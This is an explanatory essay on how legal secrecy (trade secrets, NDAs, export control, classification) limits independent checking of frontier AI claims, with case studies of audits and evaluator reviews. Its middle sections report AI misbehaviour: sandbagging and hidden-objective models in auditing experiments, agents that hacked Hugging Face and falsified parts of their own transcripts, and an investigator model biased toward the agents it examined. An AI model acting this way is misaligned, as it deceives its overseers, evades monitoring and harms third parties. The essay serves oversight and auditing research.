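# How legal secrecy limits independent checking of claims about frontier AI models

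## Claims about AI models and what it takes to check them

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a model as frontier if its performance on a broad set of tests is no more than a year behind the best. Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI build these models and usually keep them closed. Customers send text to the model over the internet and read its replies, while the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, stay on servers the company controls.

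The companies also make claims about their models. A claim here means any statement that could turn out to be false, including statements about how much computing power went into training, what the model can do or refuses to do, and who inside the company approved the release. Many of these claims appear in a system card, a report that the developer publishes alongside a new model. Customers, insurers and legislators need to know whether the claims are true, but they cannot get much of the evidence because companies own most of it and governments restrict some of it. Checking a claim is therefore a legal problem as well as a technical one.

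In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, Anthropic says that the model does not cross CB-2, a threshold for chemical and biological weapons risk. A model crosses CB-2 if a well-resourced team could use it in place of the few world-leading specialists whose scarcity is now the main barrier to new chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic already treats the model as past a lower threshold, CB-1, which concerns help with known weapons for people with basic technical training. The company holds its CB-2 judgment "with some uncertainty." In June, it had called the same verdict on the previous model, Mythos 5, "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models.

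### Verification, transparency, evaluation and audit

Verifying a claim means finding out whether it is true. Verification is independent when the person checking is outside the claimant's control and uses evidence that the claimant did not select alone. If an outside biologist reads only the developer's own summary of its tests, the check is not independent, because the developer does not control the biologist but did select all the evidence.

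Transparency means publishing information. Anthropic's card runs to more than two hundred pages and describes the biological tests in great detail, but a reader still has to trust that the tests went as described. Evaluation means measuring, which a developer can do alone, and Anthropic ran most of the tests of Mythos 5.1 in-house. In an audit, a qualified party examines a company's records, technology and claims and judges them against a standard. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to make this judgment as well as verify claims, because a true claim can be worthless. For example, a company may be telling the truth when it says it "thought about safety" before a release, but confirming this doesn't make anyone safer.

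The standard for judging a claim can also change. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a section on an updated threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on that document, Mowshowitz objects that the new wording covers only whether a model can substitute for scarce experts and leaves out other ways it might help. When Anthropic placed the next model, Mythos 5.2, below CB-2 as well, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with the decision but asked what higher number would have changed it. That complaint is fair, and more access to the model would not resolve it, because a checker needs to know what the threshold is before testing whether the model meets it.

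### Five kinds of claim

Claims about frontier models fall into roughly five kinds, and each needs different evidence. The examples in the table are invented.

| Kind of claim | Example | Evidence that would settle it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training data and compute | "We filtered dangerous virology out of the training data." | The data, or a controlled way to search it; the filtering code; logs of training runs; records of computing use, compared with the hardware |
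| Measured capabilities | "The model scores below the danger threshold." | Outputs on a sound test, including from a version that does not refuse; experiments on the weights |
| Behavior | "The model refuses to help people evade DNA screening." | Outputs over many prompts and dates; the model's written reasoning and internal activity; logs of real use |
| Safeguards | "Filters check all traffic for weapons requests." | Attempts to defeat the filters; configuration records and logs that show where the filters ran |
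| Company practices | "The safety team can stop a release." | Board minutes, approval emails, decision logs, interviews with staff |

Claims that a model cannot do something, such as the biological claim, are harder to check than claims that it can, which a single success proves. Even a hundred failures may only mean that the testers went about it badly.

A model's behavior is easier to observe, but it can change over time, so a claim about what a model refuses needs a test date. *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026), by the evaluator SecureBio, reports repeated runs of 542 biology prompts, some hazardous and some benign, across models from ten developers. Most scores barely changed between early October and early November, but one Anthropic model's score for answering benign prompts rose from about 37% to 57%.

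Gaps in safeguards may lie where outsiders never look. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that Anthropic's biological classifiers (small models that screen conversations for weapons content) did not run on its contractors' traffic for eleven months. Tests of the public product could not have revealed this because the public does not use that channel, but the company's logs and configuration records could. Anthropic disclosed the gap itself and revised its earlier verdict downward.

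Claims about training data are among the hardest for outsiders to check, because they can infer little about the data from a model's outputs. Anthropic describes the data behind Mythos 5.1 as a "proprietary mix" of public web pages, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models. An outsider would have to inspect the data itself to find out how much virology it contains.

### Kinds of access

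A checker gets the evidence in the table by one of three routes. The first is black-box access, in which the checker sends inputs to the model and reads its outputs. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats this as the minimum for any audit because it yields concrete evidence about the system itself rather than about a description of it. But *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that sampling cannot efficiently cover the vast space of possible inputs, so the result depends heavily on the checker's skill at prompting.

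White-box access lets the checker see the weights and the model's internal activity, or run analyses on them. The checker can then look for a suppressed ability directly, or retrain the model a little and see whether the ability surfaces. Brundage and colleagues include the training data in white-box access, while *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* usually leaves it out. Intermediate arrangements include showing the checker the probability the model assigns to each possible next word.

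The remaining way to check a claim is through the developer's documents and staff. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) calls this "outside-the-box" access and includes in it methods, code, data, documentation and internal test results. Brundage and colleagues add board minutes, approval emails, signed statements by managers, attendance at meetings and interviews. These sources are nearly the only evidence about company practices, because prompting a model cannot reveal, for example, who overruled whom in a decision.

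Developers have more to lose with each deeper level of access they grant. Charnock and colleagues warn that even next-word probabilities can let a clever tester work out a model's size and parts of its architecture. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* makes the general point that, setting resources aside, stronger access brings an auditor closer to being able to rebuild the system from scratch. A competitor would therefore want the same deep access that auditors want to support their conclusions.

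### Three bodies of secrecy law

Under trade secret law, a company that owns valuable information and guards it can sue people who misuse it. The company can also require outside testers to sign a confidentiality contract before they see anything.

Export control law restricts which countries' nationals may receive certain information. A government can require a license before anyone sends controlled technology abroad or, in some cases, shows it to a foreign colleague in the same building.

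When a government classifies information, it restricts access to people who have a security clearance and need the information for their work. Neither the developer nor an outside scientist can waive that rule.

Companies can also withhold information because they fear misuse, even when none of these laws applies. In its risk report on an earlier model, Mythos Preview, Anthropic said it had cut some passages because they could help people do harm and others because they were commercially sensitive. The company made both kinds of cut itself and promised to ask the reviewers who see the full text whether the cuts were appropriate.

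### The biological claim in four parts

The claim that a model "does not cross the danger threshold" combines the four statements below. A reader can rely on it only if all four are true, and secrecy can interfere with checking any of them.

| What has to be true | What a checker needs | Secrecy rules that can block the check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The test was sound | Tasks, answer keys, grading rules | Trade secrecy; classification, if the tasks draw on a government's weapons knowledge; export control, if they contain controlled technical data and the checker is a foreign national |
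| The tested model is the released one | Both sets of weights, or records that link them | Trade secrecy; export control, where it covers weights and the checker is a foreign national |
| The testers tried the model at full strength | A version that does not refuse, plus time and computing power | Trade secrecy; export control, where it covers that version or the help it gives |
| The developer reported the score correctly | Transcripts, scoring code, discarded runs | Trade secrecy; classification, if a government laboratory ran the test |

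**Was the test sound?** *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, describes a common worry that a test of knowledge about pathogens may measure general microbiology and reveal little about a model's ability to help build a weapon. Anthropic relied heavily on experts who worked through attack scenarios with the model and then rated its help from 0 to 4. Two of the chemistry experts rated it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist. A third gave it a 0, meaning it offered nothing useful beyond textbooks and simple web searches. The public can read the rating scale but not the scenarios, which could be misused, and so cannot tell whether the third expert had a harder problem, a worse session or higher standards.

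Some tests also lose their value once they are public. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quotes OpenAI's description of an internal test built on 21 experimental results that seven academics had not yet published. A model is unlikely to have memorized unpublished results, but outsiders have to trust that the answers are correct. The Forum notes that when a test concerns weapons, the relevant knowledge may be classified, and the developer may not have it either.

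Anthropic's card makes it hard to tell whether the tested model is the released one. In the summary of findings, Anthropic states that all the evaluations in that section ran on the final snapshot of Mythos 5.1. Two pages later, it explains that several scores, including some from the expert exercises, came from an earlier "helpful-only" snapshot, which lacked the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. The automated tests aimed at CB-2 did use the final version. Anthropic calls the earlier snapshot representative, and it may well be, but a checker would need both snapshots, or the records of the training between them, to confirm the resemblance.

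A model also differs from the product built on it. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two as the same underlying model, with Fable open to everyone and carrying strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards. The CB-2 claim is about the underlying model, but a member of the public who asks Fable about weapons mostly learns about the safeguards.

Even when a developer cooperates, the model may change while an outside evaluator is testing it. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) records that the evaluator got access to OpenAI's model on October 26, gave preliminary findings on October 30, received new configurations on November 6 and delivered its final report on November 13, four days before the public release. With the external biology filters off, the first version refused only 2.1% of requests on a test of evading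 DNA-synthesis screening. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused all of them. The outside check led to an improvement, but the update also made the first results out of date.

**Did the tests measure the model's full ability?** A model that refuses a task scores badly on it even if it could do the work, so Anthropic used the helpful-only version. Even that version refused or underperformed on a small fraction of the biology tasks. Anthropic believes this did not significantly affect its conclusions.

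An outside critique, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, questions the resources given to the model in one test, which involved designing RNA sequences. The model had two hours of tool use and one million tokens (fragments of words), and the reviewers estimate that the human comparison group had two to ten times the resources. They recommend that Anthropic give the model more resources and show how the score changes. Anthropic could easily run this experiment, but the reviewers could not, because they had only public evidence. Even a willing developer cannot always provide access. According to Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, access to those two models stopped on June 12, 2026, after a US export-control directive.

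**Did the developer report the score correctly?** Even an honestly reported score can depend on how the test was run and graded. Anthropic recently updated its software for the Virology Capabilities Test. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.59 and Mythos 5 scored 0.56 with the old software, but they scored 0.55 and 0.59 with the new software, which reversed their order. Anthropic disclosed the differences and considers them too small to be meaningful, which seems right. But if a score were close to a threshold, a shift of that size could change whether the model is judged to have crossed it. Scoring rules also affect results. SecureBio excludes refused questions when it calculates accuracy on its knowledge tests, which is sensible but gives a different number from counting refusals as failures.

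The most direct way to check a test result is to rerun the test with a nearly identical model, the exact prompts and the scoring rules. The Frontier Model Forum concedes that exact replication may be infeasible where the method depends on a company's intellectual property. Developers sometimes offer an assurance instead. Charnock and colleagues cite a case in which OpenAI attested to METR, an independent evaluator, that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results, which METR had not seen.

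The reviewers of the Mythos 5.1 claim agreed that the model probably falls short of CB-2. But they had to take Anthropic's scores as given, so their agreement supports only the inference from those scores to the conclusion. Outside firms helped Anthropic design tests and run exercises, but the reviewers found no disclosure that a third party had checked the CB-2 claim against non-public evidence. They propose that an outside assessor should at least get all the non-public data behind the decision and answers to follow-up questions, as SecureBio did for a recent Anthropic risk report.

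## What checkers find with more access and with less

Secrecy would do little to limit independent checking if outsiders who could only chat with a model reached the same conclusions as those with its weights and the company's files. Researchers test this by planting a secret in a model and asking people who don't know it to find it. Because the researchers know the answer, they can count how often the search succeeds.

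### Experiments with planted secrets

Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a language model to pursue an objective and conceal it, in the experiment that later ones build on (*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, March 2025). Four teams that did not know the objective then investigated the model, and three identified the objective (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, *AuditBench*, 2026).

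That result is encouraging, but one model and four teams are too few to show much about how access affects success. If each team had only a 40% chance of success, three or more would still succeed about 18% of the time. The teams may also have differed in skill and luck, so the single failure doesn't show that the team's level of access was the cause.

Sheshadri and colleagues built a larger test. They gave each copy of an open model, Llama 3.3 70B, one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering users or favoring a particular country. They planted each behavior in two ways, with example conversations and with documents describing the behavior, an idea they took from the Marks experiment. They then used two methods to train the models not to admit the behavior when asked, which made 56 models in all. The investigator was an AI agent, a model that works through a task in many steps with software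 tools. It ran 16 times on each model with each set of tools, and a run succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right.

The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs using only ordinary chat. The best results came from black-box tools in which a helper model wrote many varied prompts. Success rose to 58.0% when the target continued raw text outside the chat format, to 53.2% when it wrote the user's next message, and to 51.6% when the tester chose the opening words of its reply. White-box tools did worse than these black-box tools, raising average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit. One white-box tool, which pushes the model's internal activity in an "honest" direction, cut overall success to 22.3%.

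This is the best evidence that checkers can do without the weights, and it should count for something. But the investigator was a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and Sheshadri and colleagues found that it often underused its tools or misread their results. A better investigator might learn more from the same internal data. The black-box gains also shrank or vanished on the hardest models, which learned from example conversations and had the stronger training against confessing. The tools that did best also need features that a chat window lacks, such as raw text continuation. A checker who gets only the public product is closer to 35.5% than to 58%, even though the term "black-box access" covers both cases.

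Other comparisons gave mixed results. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) describes a method that changes a concept inside the model and checks the effect on the output. The method often found substantial bias where a conventional black-box test found little. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) includes a model that refused to answer a question while its internal activity pointed strongly to "female." In *How to train your model organism* (2026), the value of white-box tools depended on the planted bias. All three tools helped auditors find a racial bias, but for an age bias one of them lowered the recovery score by 0.21. Whether deeper access helps or misleads an auditor therefore depends on the kind of secret a model has, which the auditor can't know in advance.

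For a claim like Anthropic's about biological weapons, the worst hidden problem would be an ability that the model does not show on tests. Researchers call this sandbagging. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) set up a contest on sandbagging at the UK AI Security Institute, with partners at Anthropic and the research group FAR.AI. One team trained five models. Two of them scored below their real ability on some tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three did not sandbag but had odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to confuse the auditors. The Marks experiment had no such decoys, so it could not measure false alarms.

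The auditing team first had 160 person-hours to prompt the five models, read their transcripts and monitor their internal activity. It classified only one correctly, missing one of the two sandbagging models and wrongly flagging all three that were not sandbagging. With another 80 person-hours and permission to retrain the models, it classified two correctly, fewer than the 2.5 that coin flips would get on average.

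The retraining worked much better than the auditors' verdicts suggest. Training on a single correct answer from the test brought out the full ability of every sandbagging model. It sometimes also raised the scores of models that weren't sandbagging, so the auditors struggled to tell the two apart. That confusion matters less when checking whether a model crosses a danger threshold, because the checker mainly needs to know what the model can do. The right to retrain a model is therefore very useful for checking a capability claim. Taylor and colleagues warn that a password-locked model's full ability may be easier to bring out than that of a model that underperforms for other reasons, and that a single auditing team gives no statistical guarantee.

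### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then let three outside researchers examine the agents' records. Two were from METR and one was from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. On August 26, the researchers published a 91-page analysis and OpenAI published a 37-page report, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

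METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on two sets of records and interviews with nine OpenAI researchers. The first set is a copy of the message board the agents used to communicate, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. It contains more than 70,000 messages and files. The second is about 1,300 transcripts showing each agent's actions and unedited written reasoning. From this evidence, the report estimates that about 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 joined the attack.

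The records also changed the explanation of why the attack happened. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, a news story about OpenAI's first account, described the break-in as an attempt to steal solutions to the test. METR found that many agents already had a way to produce the expected answers. Their written reasoning showed that they expected OpenAI's scoring software to reject answers found by the wrong route, and that they were mostly looking for clues about how the software worked. The software made no such check. Hugging Face could not have learned this from its own logs, because only OpenAI had the agents' reasoning.

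The three visits come close to a natural experiment on access, since the same people studied the same incident with more and more evidence.

| Visit | Records the investigators had | What they could conclude |
| --- | --- | --- |
| July 29–31 | About 80 transcripts and part of the message board; later about 200 more transcripts and the full board | A partial draft, with no confident conclusions |
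| August 5–6 | About 285 transcripts and the full board | The main kinds of messages and how agents reasoned about ethics; still unsure how well the agents coordinated |
| August 15–16 | About 1,300 transcripts and the full board | The history of the large group projects; the discovery that some agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts |

More time and better analysis explain some of the progress, and an earlier search for deception had missed the falsified transcripts. But the smaller collection, which OpenAI had assembled by searching for signs of the intrusion, also turned out to hold only about 30% of the relevant activity. The larger collection followed a simpler rule and included the agents that had touched the main board. To test its completeness, METR drew 100 random messages, looked for the action that produced each one, and found 93 of those actions. Without that kind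 of check, an investigator can't tell whether a record is complete.

The investigators could not run the internal model behind about 95% of the agents in the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. They therefore could not change the situation slightly and see whether the agents still attacked. OpenAI also set the dates and limited the work to seven agreed questions, so METR did not examine whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, or how their training had produced the behavior. In a post before its report, METR had argued that investigators of such incidents should be able to run the models involved and study the training data.

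The investigators also had too much text to read without AI agents. They mainly used GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind the remaining 5% or so of the attackers. METR found that it often favored the agents it was reading about, and could not rule out that it had misled the investigators.

OpenAI could redact non-public information before publication. METR's private report quoted more than 100 passages of raw reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only thirty in the public version, and METR paraphrased others. In its summary of the redactions, METR says that, except where noted, they removed nothing important to the conclusions. METR also admits that it weighed the risk of discouraging companies from inviting investigators again while drafting the report.

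In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, OpenAI decided which questions about its own conduct the investigators could answer. They did not assess OpenAI's safeguards or the company's own investigation. This limited scope is a stronger objection to calling the report independent than OpenAI's control over the text. One commenter on the version posted to the forum LessWrong argued that this control means nobody should call the report independent. That goes too far, because by the last visit the investigators were using a broad set of records similar to the one they had asked for, and they had tested whether it was complete.

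### A hidden contract behind a score

Records about the people who ran a test can matter as much as records about the model. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its model o3 had solved about 25% of FrontierMath, a set of difficult math problems from the research institute Epoch AI. The best previous score was about 2%. The problems were new and unpublished, so they could not have been in public training data, and the benchmark appeared to come from a neutral party.

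OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, Epoch AI's math benchmark. Epoch's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned and owned 300 of the problems and had the solutions, except for 50 that Epoch was setting aside. Epoch's contract required OpenAI's permission before it disclosed the company's role, and OpenAI gave that permission only ahead of the o3 announcement. The first four versions of Epoch's paper did not mention OpenAI's support, according to *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, the forum post that raised the matter. More than 60 mathematicians had helped write the problems, and many had not known who was paying, as The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports. An Epoch director apologized, according to Fortune (2025).

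None of this shows that OpenAI cheated, but readers who had assumed that no developer had seen the questions now had to trust that OpenAI had not used the answers. Epoch's lead mathematician, quoted in The Decoder, said he believed OpenAI's score but that Epoch could not vouch for it until it tested o3 on 50 problems it was holding back. OpenAI would get the questions for those problems but not the solutions.

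After OpenAI released o3, Business Ghana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower* reported that the 25% was probably an upper limit, from a version with more computing power than the public one, and that Epoch's own test gave a lower score. The gap has an innocent explanation, but readers could not have learned from the original announcement who owned the test or how the tested version compared with the eventual product.

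### How much companies publish

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, led by researchers at Stanford University, scores AI developers out of 100 on how much they disclose about their flagship models and their practices, from training data to economic impact. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the third edition, covers 13 companies and gives an average score of 40, down from 58 in 2024. The companies disclosed least about training data, training compute, and how people use the models after release and the effects of that use.

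That drop overstates the change, because the 2025 edition revised its criteria and assessed some companies for the first time, including xAI and DeepSeek. The figures also don't show a steady decline, since Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues record an average of 37 for the first edition, in October 2023. But some companies' scores did fall sharply. Meta's went from 60 to 31, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*.

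Transparency scores vary widely between companies. Stanford University (2025) reports a top group at around 75, a middle group at around 35 and a bottom group at around 15, with IBM highest. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* reports that four companies that sell mainly to other businesses scored about five times as many points as the rest on "upstream" matters, meaning what goes into building a model. If some companies can publish these facts and stay in business, competition does not force all of them to keep such facts secret. Disclosure may still do more harm to a company at the frontier, where rivals have more to copy. The index also rewards companies for publishing, so it can't show whether what they publish is true.

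### Is it enough to test the outputs?

A developer could object that none of this matters much, because users only see a model's outputs. On this view, if careful testing finds no dangerous output, how the model works inside is the company's own business. The AuditBench results give this some support, since the best black-box tools found hidden behaviors in models trained not to disclose them. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) describes most outside testing as "effectively asking a machine whether it is safe," which understates what such testing can find.

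But the attack that harmed Hugging Face, a bystander, undercuts the premise. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* states that the model behind most of the attack was an internal prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release. The model had no public users, so testing OpenAI's products would not have exposed it.

Examining a model's outputs also cannot settle claims about its training data or the company's practices, and published documents may not settle them either. Brundage and colleagues note that public information rarely shows whether a company softened or withheld negative findings. Testers can miss behavior too, because they may never type the phrase that triggers a hidden response. Charnock and colleagues report that black-box methods have proved unreliable at finding such backdoors.

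The stronger objections to giving evaluators more access are the risk of leaks and the cost. Charnock and colleagues point out that an evaluator who retrains a model or studies its safety filters learns how to defeat those filters, and that evaluators who work for several developers may carry know-how from one to another. Tlaie and Farrell add that remote access gives foreign governments and other attackers a new way to steal the model. They prefer evaluations on the developer's premises but thought these were not feasible in 2025.

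Staff time and release dates also limit outside checking. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, but outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. Longer testing can delay a release and take up more of the time of the employees who oversee it. The Hugging Face investigation required its researchers' time and about $400,000 worth of computing credits, which OpenAI supplied.

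These drawbacks depend on the kind of access. Charnock and colleagues suggest that evaluators could run many deeper tests through an interface while the weights stay on the developer's servers. To correct the story about the agents' motives, METR needed transcripts, messages and a way to check that they were complete, but not the weights. Those records also contained secrets, and OpenAI removed some details of how it had trained and used the main model, but a thief could not have used the records to run the model.

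## Trade secrets and the contracts that outside evaluators sign

In exchange for access, METR agreed to let OpenAI cut passages from METR's report on the Hugging Face attack. Evaluators who want access beyond the public product usually sign a similar contract, and trade secret law gives developers a strong reason to ask for one.

### What counts as a trade secret

The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets the owner of a trade secret sue in a US federal court. The United States Code's *Definitions* (2021) covers "all forms and types of financial, business, scientific, technical, economic, or engineering information" that meets two conditions. The owner must have taken "reasonable measures" to keep the information secret, and the information must have independent economic value, actual or potential, because other people who could profit from it don't generally know it and can't readily find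 it out by proper means. An archived manual for federal prosecutors, the U.S. Department of Justice's *18 U.S.C. § 1831 Element Three*, calls this definition "very broad."

Nearly every US state has adopted some version of the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, a model law with almost the same two conditions. Its examples include formulas, compilations, programs, methods and processes. EU Directive 2016/943 sets three conditions. The information must not be generally known or readily accessible to people who normally deal with that kind of information, either as a whole or in the precise arrangement of its parts. It must have commercial value because it is secret. Whoever lawfully controls it must have taken reasonable steps to keep it secret.

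A company does not have to register a trade secret or prove in advance that it has one. Hattingh (2025), in *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem*, points out that whether something is a trade secret is often settled only in court. Until then, a company has an incentive to treat information as protected even if it may not qualify.

To get a patent, an inventor must publish how the invention works. In return, the inventor can stop everyone else from using it, including people who invent it independently, usually for 20 years from filing. A trade secret lasts as long as it stays secret, and its owner has no claim against someone who makes the same discovery independently. Copyright protects the way a person expressed an idea, such as the text of a program, but not the method behind it.

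A contract can also protect confidential information that isn't a trade secret. An awkward email to the board may be worth nothing to a rival, but someone who has agreed in a contract to keep it private still breaks the contract by publishing it.

### Hard cases

Model weights easily meet the definition of a trade secret because they are expensive to produce, developers guard them, and a rival who obtained them could run the model immediately. A developer that publishes its weights gives up trade secret protection for them.

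Training data is harder to classify as a trade secret because much of it comes from public web pages. The pages are not secret, but the US definition includes compilations and the EU definition covers the arrangement of parts. A list of which sources a developer chose, what it excluded and how heavily it weighted the rest could therefore qualify. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 names only broad categories, such as public internet data and data from partners, without any of these details.

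Even a failed experiment can be a trade secret. The official commentary on the Uniform Act gives the example of long and expensive research proving that a process does not work, which would save a competitor the cost of trying it. Hattingh likewise counts knowledge of what does not work among an AI company's possible secrets. This complicates safety checks, because an evaluator would want to know about a safeguard that the developer tried and abandoned.

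Test methods may or may not qualify as trade secrets. Hattingh imagines a new and very efficient test that a competitor could rebuild from its basic premise, so the developer might withhold the whole procedure. But developers keep many safety tests private so that models can't memorize the answers. That is a good reason for secrecy, though it isn't the economic value that the definition of a trade secret requires.

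Hattingh thinks that even the fact that a model can do something could qualify as a trade secret, if the company treats it as a secret and revealing it would weaken the company's competitive position. That seems right before a release, since rivals who know that a result is possible know where to spend their money. After the release, customers may discover the ability by using the product, which makes the claim much weaker. The claim is also weak for a bad safety result. If a model can help with a weapons task, the company has reason to fear embarrassment and regulation, but a competitor would learn little that it could use.

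### How the contract takes over

None of these laws stops a company from showing its secrets to an outsider, but they protect those secrets only if the company takes reasonable measures to guard them. If a developer let a visiting researcher read its training logs without a promise of confidentiality, a future defendant could argue that the developer had never properly guarded them. The developer therefore asks the researcher to sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), promising to keep the material secret and to use it only for an agreed purpose.

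An evaluator who signs a confidentiality agreement and then publishes a trade secret without permission can be sued for misappropriation as well as breach of contract. Under US federal law, misappropriation includes disclosing a secret without the owner's consent after learning it under a duty to keep it secret or limit its use. If the misappropriation was willful and malicious, a federal court can award additional damages of up to twice the ordinary amount.

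Because the evaluator now needs the developer's consent, the developer can set conditions on which model the evaluator sees, which questions it may ask, how long it has and who reads the draft. The Frontier Model Forum recommends giving assessors "only the minimum information necessary" and wants them to show that they can protect it before they receive it. An NDA can also cover more than the statute does, since the parties can agree to treat almost anything as confidential. The evaluator may therefore have to keep a bad safety result confidential even if the result doesn't meet the legal definition of a trade secret.

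The same promise can keep evaluators from sharing their findings with each other. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes how METR received permission to talk to Apollo Research, another evaluator, about what Apollo had seen while testing an early version of Claude Opus 4.

Some ways of learning a trade secret don't require the owner's consent. The US definition of "improper means" excludes independent derivation and reverse engineering (working out how a product was made by studying it). The EU directive has similar rules. Outsiders have the most freedom to study models with public weights. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports, 12 of them partnerships with developers. The three without company involvement all concern models from DeepSeek and Alibaba, Chinese companies that publish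 the weights of many of their models.

A closed model's terms of service can forbid much of the study that trade secret law allows. Customers can reach the model only through an account, and they have to accept the company's terms to open one. OpenAI's terms of use, for example, have forbidden attempts to discover the underlying components of its models. The EU directive partly allows for such terms, because it lets a person learn a secret by studying a product in their lawful possession only if they have no valid duty not to acquire it. In the United States, it is less clear that breaking a ban on reverse engineering makes reverse engineering an "improper" way to learn a secret. But the company can sue for breach of contract or, much more simply, close the account.

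### What METR could check and publish

OpenAI gave METR more access for its August 2025 evaluation of GPT-5 than it had for earlier models. In Transformer's *GPT-5 is no slowdown*, METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, credited this access and better methods for a "more meaningful evaluation." METR also gave OpenAI an "assurance checklist" of conditions that had to hold for its results to be reliable but that it could not check itself. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), OpenAI's answers made METR more confident that its measurements were not misleading.

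METR did the evaluation under an NDA, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the text. Lucas Sato of METR later listed the redactions, which removed details and exact wording from the checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report. Sato added that the redactions did not affect METR's conclusions or tone. That may well be true, but readers could not see the exact promises on which part of the conclusion rested.

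That November, METR published a summary of the assurances behind its evaluation of a later model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. OpenAI had told METR, among other things, that it had not artificially suppressed the relevant abilities and had put no direct training pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning. METR assumed these statements were true without verifying them. It also needed support for its forecast that, over the next six months, models would remain less than 50% likely to complete software tasks that take an expert 20 hours. METR disclosed only that OpenAI had "shared confidential information related to our assumptions." Readers can't tell whether that information strengthened the forecast or merely failed to contradict it.

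METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report went further, because it examined the company's redactions as well as its argument. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) had concluded that there was a very low risk of Anthropic's models taking harmful actions on their own that contribute to a catastrophe. METR read both the full and the redacted versions. It considered how much Anthropic had cut, whether the stated reasons were sound, whether the cuts balanced the company's interests against the public's, and whether they affected any of METR's disagreements with the report.

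METR found the redactions small, clearly marked and justified on balance. They concerned how Anthropic filters its training data, how it trains its models, how the models differ across generations, and the state of its internal research. Only two redacted items mattered to METR's assessment: an estimate of how much more effective computing power Anthropic had used to train Opus 4 than an earlier model, and details about how Opus 4 differed from Opus 4.1. At METR's request, Anthropic added a public summary of what it had shared. Readers still had to rely on METR's assessment of the computing estimate, which METR could not directly verify and had to take on trust from Anthropic.

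METR's follow-up questions did uncover an error, however. Anthropic had first said that its training put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure matters because it can teach a model to keep bad intentions out of its reasoning, where monitors would look for them. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated again, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. To test the company's answers, METR also asked to interview employees who had not seen them. By publication it had interviewed only one, whose account was not substantially inconsistent with Anthropic's.

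METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) examined five redactions in a report on Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had attributed four of them to "intellectual property protection." METR found that one of those four was commercially sensitive but contained no intellectual property, and that Anthropic could have published part of one redacted passage with little downside. METR also dropped some objections after private correspondence. For example, it had wanted to know why Opus 4.6 refused less often than earlier models to help with AI safety research. Anthropic's private explanation satisfied METR, but the public doesn't know what it was.

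A second review in May, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low, but finds Anthropic's evidence inadequate. The main evidence was a survey of 16 employees about whether the model could soon replace an entry-level researcher. Anthropic had written that none believed it met the threshold, but METR learned through correspondence that one respondent had never directly answered the question. METR expected Anthropic to correct the claim. An outsider with only the published report could not have challenged it on these grounds.

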